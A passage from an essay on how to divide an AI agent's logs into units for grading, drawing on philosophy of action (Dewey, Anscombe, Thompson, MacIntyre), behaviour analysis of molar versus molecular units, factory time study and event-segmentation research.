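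An agent's past also differs from the one Bergson describes. Each new note in the melody changes how we hear the whole phrase, but in most current language models, later tokens affect only what the model does next and don't alter the stored results for earlier tokens. The context is a numbered row of tokens, which is very close to the side-by-side arrangement Bergson contrasts with lived time.

The software can also shorten the row, and an evaluator can change what it contains, as Sinha and colleagues did with a model's past answers. Bergson held that separating inner states from one another alters them deeply, so we could not remove a person's past piece by piece. An evaluator can, however, delete or change one of an agent's earlier actions and measure how much the next action depended on it.

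## Can the parts of an action be understood apart from the whole?

Even a complete log of an agent's steps may not show whether a given step was right. Opening last year's price list is a mistake if the agent is pricing this year's orders, but correct if it is comparing prices between years. The meaning of a step depends partly on the action it belongs to, so this problem would remain even if Bergson were wrong about continuity.

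Philosophers and psychologists have debated since the 1890s whether the parts of an action can be understood apart from the whole. Researchers who measure behaviour have still had to divide it into units, and some of their choices are easier to defend than others.

### The child and the candle

The American philosopher John Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), criticised the habit of dividing behaviour into stimuli and responses. He used an example already familiar to psychologists, in which a child sees a candle, reaches for it, gets burnt and pulls back. On the usual account, the light is a stimulus and reaching is the response, then the burn is a second stimulus and pulling back is a second response.

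Dewey replies that the sequence begins with an act of looking, which involves moving the eyes and head as well as having a sensation. Looking then guides the arm throughout the reach, so the arm wanders if the child's eyes do. The burn completes this act. The child learns from it only because the pain belongs to the same experience as the sight of the flame. The next time, the child sees the flame as a light that means pain.

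Dewey treats stimulus and response as roles within one coordinated act, and the same event can play either or both. A sudden noise is a different experience for someone who is reading, hunting or keeping watch alone at night. Hearing it as a particular kind of sound also requires turning the head and shifting attention, which are already responses.

An agent's log is similarly divided into actions and observations. But an agent runs tests to see the result, and the result can be understood only in light of the edit before it. This is why the models and the answer key in *AgentAtlas* could place the same error at different steps. Dewey would probably say that the decision and the observation were two phases of one faulty act.

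Dewey doesn't rule out dividing behaviour into parts. He calls the usual account of a child reaching for a candle a "rough practical way" of describing what happens, and says we may ignore what a person was doing before a noise if it makes no difference to what follows. In a settled habit, such as walking, he accepts calling one small act the stimulus to the next, because each has a fixed place in reaching an end.

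Dewey objects to describing unsettled behaviour in the same way. A child who has sometimes enjoyed reaching for a bright light and sometimes been burnt doesn't yet know what kind of light this one is, and finding out is the same problem as deciding whether to reach. Dewey thinks it is a fallacy to describe a process using distinctions that hold only once it is complete. Anyone who labels failed runs can make this mistake. Once they know that the price list was out of date, they can see opening it as a wrong choice between two files, though the agent may only have been finding out what the files were.

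Dong and Chen (2022), in *Deweyan Reflex Arc*, note that cognitive scientists still often use the paper.

### One action under several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man moving his arm up and down. He is working a pump that replenishes a house's water supply, and the water will poison the people who live there. Anscombe argues that he is performing one action with several true descriptions, rather than a separate action for each description.

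The descriptions of an action have an order, which we can find by asking "Why?". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* begins the series with a man who is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and pumping water because he is replenishing the supply. Each answer describes the same action more broadly. Eventually he may name something he hopes will happen later, which no longer describes what he is doing now.

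An action can succeed under one description and fail under another. If the pump works but nobody drinks the water, the man has replenished the supply but poisoned no one. In the revenue example, the same tool call can be described as running a script, pricing the orders, and helping to prepare the clerk's file. It succeeded as running a script but failed as pricing the orders, because the prices were old. A grader who gives the call a single score has chosen one of these descriptions, perhaps without noticing.

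The broader descriptions also take longer to check. Anscombe asks when the man poisons the inhabitants, since he may have stopped pumping hours before they drink. An evaluator can tell at once whether a script ran, but whether the script helped produce a correct file may depend on prices, customers and regions the agent has not yet looked at.

Anscombe also gives a condition for doing one thing in order to bring about another. The person must treat acting for that purpose as incompatible with accepting that "if you do that, it won't happen." An evaluator could test whether an agent meets this condition by pausing it after it opens the price list and telling it that the list is out of date. If the agent understands this and still uses the list, it is not trying to price the orders correctly.

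That would be evidence about how the agent's steps fit together, and the evaluator wouldn't have to decide whether the agent has mental states. Philosophers disagree about whether intention is a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep opposition between accounts that explain intentional action by such a state and those that don't.

### Breaking eggs to make an omelette

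The American philosopher Michael Thompson develops the second kind of account in his book *Life and Action*. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he starts from ordinary answers such as "I'm breaking eggs because I'm making an omelette", which explain one action by another that is under way, without mentioning a desire. Thompson thinks explanations by desires, such as flipping a switch because you want the light on, work the same way. Both place the action in "a developing process".

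He relies on a distinction in grammar. "I walked to school" means that I got there, but "I was walking to school" could be true even if I turned back halfway. Similarly, an agent that reaches its step limit may have been preparing a good report without finishing it. We can therefore understand its steps as parts of preparing a report, even though it never completed that action. A grader can reasonably give credit for unfinished work if there is evidence of what the agent was doing.

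Thompson also claims, in a passage quoted in lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, that every completed intentional action can explain some smaller thing the agent did. If I intentionally made an omelette, there was something I did because I was making it. If that smaller action was also intentional, it must explain something smaller still, and so on without end. But a language model's output has smallest pieces, its tokens, so anyone who applies Thompson's view to agents has to say that below some level the pieces are not intentional actions. Tokens would then be a poor unit for judging what the agent did, even if they are convenient for measuring cost.

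Zheng objects in *A New Kind of Action Explanation and The Life of Complex Action* that Thompson considers only how a part relates to the whole. Two actions can also be separate parts of a third. A cook making an omelette might heat the pan now because she is already beating the eggs, even though heating the pan isn't part of beating them. Judging whether she heated the pan at the right time requires knowing something about what she was doing with the eggs, as well as the recipe.

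### How much of the history does a grader need?

Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher best known for *After Virtue* (1981), goes further, arguing that we can't understand an action without knowing the longer history it belongs to. A man digging in his garden might be taking exercise, preparing for winter or trying to please his wife. Each explanation belongs to a different story, about his health, the household's yearly routine or his marriage. *The Virtues of Alasdair MacIntyre*, published in First Things, presents these arguments about what makes actions intelligible as the centre of MacIntyre's work.

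For an agent, the relevant history may begin before the run does. If the clerk wants the revenue file for a tax return, every price has to be right, but slightly old prices may do no harm if the clerk only wants a rough idea of which region is largest. The log starts with the clerk's first message, so it might be identical in both cases if the clerk never mentioned the purpose. A grader with the complete log then couldn't tell how serious the mistake was.

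Whether a step is correct may depend on the action it serves, so a grader can't always judge the step alone. If two reports have to use the same date format, a grader can judge the second by remembering the format of the first. An action's purpose is harder to supply, because it may not appear in any earlier step. In Arike and colleagues' trading experiment, the same purchase of shares in a polluting company could be right while the agent was meant to be raising money and wrong afterwards.

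Step scores are still possible, though. In the trading experiment, the researchers knew what the agent was supposed to be doing in each quarter, so they could score its purchases. In most evaluations, graders can get this from the task description. I think MacIntyre is right that an action needs a history to be intelligible, but a grader rarely needs all of it. The man's marriage doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether he has dug deep enough to plant potatoes. We can apply Dewey's remark about the noise here and leave out whatever makes no difference to the question.

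### Pecks or patterns of activity?

Behaviour analysts, who study how consequences affect what animals and people do, have argued for decades about the units of behaviour. In the older, "molecular" view, behaviour consists of separate responses, such as a pigeon's pecks at a key. William Baum (2002), in *From molecular to molar*, argues for replacing it with a "molar" view, in which behaviour consists of activities that take up varying amounts of time.

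Baum's simplest argument is that nobody can identify an activity at a single moment. In *Multiscale behavior analysis and molar behaviorism*, Baum (2018) gives the example of a photograph of a person holding an open book. The person might be reading, looking something up or pretending to read, and only what happens before and after can show which. Activities also contain smaller ones. An hour of tennis includes serving, returning shots and keeping score. In *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm*, Baum (2026) adds that a serve has its own parts, such as placing the feet and throwing up the ball, which work together to get the ball over the net.

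He also argues from experiments. On a ratio schedule, an animal gets food after a certain number of responses. On an interval schedule, it gets food for its first response after a certain time has passed. Animals respond extremely fast on ratio schedules and at a moderate rate on interval schedules.

Molecular theorists explain the moderate rate on interval schedules by noting that a response after a long pause is more likely to bring food. Baum replies that animals should then slow down until every response brings food, but they don't. The theory also can't explain the very fast responding on ratio schedules, where the length of the pause doesn't affect the chance of food. Baum looks instead at how the overall rate of responding affects the overall rate of food. The table shows an interval schedule with an average wait of one minute and a ratio schedule that delivers food once per 60 responses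 on average.

| Responses per minute | Food per minute, interval schedule | Food per minute, ratio schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 120 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

If responses come at random times at a rate of $B$ per minute, the interval schedule gives $B/(B+1)$ meals per minute. Responding faster always earns more meals on the ratio schedule, but beyond about ten responses a minute it earns hardly any more on the interval schedule. No single response can show this relation, because it holds between the response rate and the meal rate. We still have to count responses to find it, so the example supports looking at long periods more than giving up units.

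Charles Shimp (2014), in *How Molecular, Molar, and Unified Analyses Change the Meaning of Behavioral Variability*, defends the study of behaviour from moment to moment. He objects that a rate discards the order of events and treats all counted responses as interchangeable. An average may also resemble none of the individual cases. Suppose every animal pauses after eating and then suddenly starts pecking at full speed, but the pause differs in length from animal to animal. The average rate will rise smoothly, although no animal sped up gradually. Zhao makes a similar point about agents, showing that mixing tasks can make the hazard appear to fall.

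Shimp's favourite example is a pair of pigeons that the psychologist B. F. Skinner taught to play a form of table tennis by rewarding behaviour that came closer and closer to what he wanted. A count of how often each bird struck the ball would leave out most of what it had learned. For Shimp, a molecular analysis can cover any length of time if it preserves the sequence of behaviour. His disagreement with Baum is less about how long the unit should be than about whether sequences or totals explain behaviour.

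### What the order of pecks shows

An experiment with two keys shows why the sequence can matter. Pigeons peck at two keys that pay on interval schedules, and their share of pecks at each key roughly matches the share of food it provides:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2} = \frac{r_1}{r_1+r_2},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the rates of pecking and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rates of food. If one key pays twice as often as the other, it should get about two thirds of the pecks.

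*The active time model of concurrent choice* (2024) finds that several theories of how the birds choose can all, in principle, produce shares like these. The order of the pecks is a harder test of these theories. When the two keys give rewards equally often, the most common pattern is to alternate. When one key gives rewards twice as often as the other, the birds tend to peck it twice and then peck the other once.

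A bird that chose each peck at random, with a two-thirds chance of picking the richer key, would have the same overall share of pecks on that key as a bird that always followed the repeating two-and-one pattern. But any six pecks in a row would fit the pattern only about 7% of the time for the random bird, compared with 100% for the other.

One explanation is that the bird picks whichever key is more likely to give food at that moment. Food stays available until the bird collects it, so the chance of finding some at a key grows with the time since the last peck there. Suppose food arrives at random, the pecks are evenly spaced, and the bird has just pecked at the poorer key and then once at the richer one. Food arrives twice as fast at the richer key, but the bird has left the poorer key alone for twice as long, so the chances are equal. If the bird pecks at the richer key a second time,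 the poorer key becomes more likely to have food.

Baum can accommodate this result by treating two-and-one as a very small-scale activity, since he allows activities that last a fraction of a second. But someone who had recorded only the totals would never have found it. Evaluators of agents have the same problem when they publish a mean step score and discard the log.

The molar view has its own difficulty, which Baum calls the accounting problem. To measure the time spent on each activity, a researcher has to decide where one stops and another starts. Lunch with a friend could count as eating, as socialising or as switching between the two. Baum proposes defining activities to suit the research question, so that they don't overlap, and having at least two observers code a recording. He accepts that this is less accurate in more natural settings.

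Baum's theory covers only living organisms. He says that robots with artificial intelligence might become an exception if their interactions with their environment grew too complex to predict from their programming.

### Adding up the motions of factory work

Factory engineers had to choose units too, and workers' pay could depend on the result. In time study, an engineer divided a job into elements and timed a trained worker on each with a stopwatch. After adding allowances for rest and unavoidable delays, the engineer had a standard time for planning production and setting bonus rates. The engineer also had to judge whether the worker was going unusually fast or slowly. To avoid this source of error, others drew up tables of standard times for the simplest motions, which they called therbligs. The time for a new job would then be

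$$T = t_1 + t_2 + \cdots + t_n,$$

where each $t_i$ comes from the table and nobody has to time the job itself.

Critics objected that the times usually came from laboratories, where conditions differed from those in a workshop. The people timed were too few to represent all workers, and the researchers rarely chose them at random. The tables were also valid only if people have no working rhythm of their own or an employer can impose one. Trade unions studied the method closely, and William Gomberg's book *A trade union analysis of time study* reached a second edition in 1955.

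If an engineer times every element during the job itself, the average times must add up to the average for the whole, however much the elements affect one another. The sum can be wrong when the engineer takes an element's time from one job and uses it in another. Suppose that moving a pin takes half a second when the worker drops it in a tray. If the worker instead has to fit it into a tight hole, the hand may slow down well before it arrives. "Move pin" then refers to two different motions, and the table has a time for only one of them.

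How much the total varies also can't be calculated from the averages alone. Suppose two elements take two and three seconds on average, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds. The total averages five seconds whether or not the elements vary independently. Its standard deviation is 0.5 seconds if they do, 0.7 if a worker who is slow on one is always proportionately slow on the other, and only 0.1 if the worker always makes up on the second element for time lost on the first. A worker with a steady rhythm might come close to this third case.

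Evaluators who test an agent on isolated steps and then predict its success on long tasks take the same risk as the engineers with their tables. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this risk by giving every call the same kind of input. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, by contrast, the model's earlier answers changed the conditions of later steps.

### Where does one action end and the next begin?

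The best evidence that divisions of behaviour are not all arbitrary comes from research on event segmentation, which studies how people divide what they see into events. In the 1970s the psychologist Darren Newtson had people watch films of someone doing ordinary things and press a button whenever they thought one meaningful action had ended and another had begun. Viewers tended to press at similar points.

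Jeffrey Zacks and Barbara Tversky later used the same method, asking people to mark either the largest or the smallest units that seemed natural to them. The boundaries of the large units tended to coincide with boundaries of small ones, as we would expect if people see small actions as parts of larger ones. People do find parts in an action, and those parts fit inside wholes, so the result supports Anscombe and Thompson as well as their critics.

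Animals' responses can show boundaries even without an observer's judgement. Falligant, Hagopian and Newland (2024), in *Bouts, Pauses, and Units of Operant Performance*, explain that responses usually come in bouts separated by pauses. The gaps between responses often fit a mixture of two exponential curves, one for short gaps within a bout and one for long gaps between bouts:

$$f(t) = q\,w e^{-wt} + (1-q)\,v e^{-vt}.$$

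Here $q$ is the share of gaps that fall within bouts, and $w$ and $v$ are the rates at which the two kinds of gap end. Suppose 90% of gaps are within bouts and average half a second, while the rest average 20 seconds. A one-second gap is then 98% likely to fall within a bout, and a five-second gap is 98% likely to separate two bouts. The two are equally likely at about three seconds, which gives a researcher a reason to divide the record at gaps longer than that, rather than every three seconds.

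Dividing responses into bouts also helps explain changes in the overall response rate. Falligant and colleagues say that gaps within a bout reflect the physical side of responding, while gaps between bouts reflect motivation. The overall rate mixes the two, so if it halves, the animal may be moving more slowly or starting bouts less often, and a drug might cause either.

Agents' logs may have boundaries of this kind, such as the changes of approach that Li and colleagues counted in web searches. Dividing a run at those changes would probably be more informative than dividing it every ten calls. Evaluators could check for such boundaries using Newtson's method. Suppose two people read a log of 100 calls and each mark ten places where the agent began doing something new. If they chose at random, we would expect them to agree on about one place, so agreement on seven would be strong evidence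 that the log has parts that readers can recognise.

Two people can agree on the boundaries and still judge a part differently. They may agree that an agent used calls 12 to 20 to price the orders, but disagree about whether it priced them well enough if one thinks the file is for a tax return and the other thinks it is for a rough comparison.
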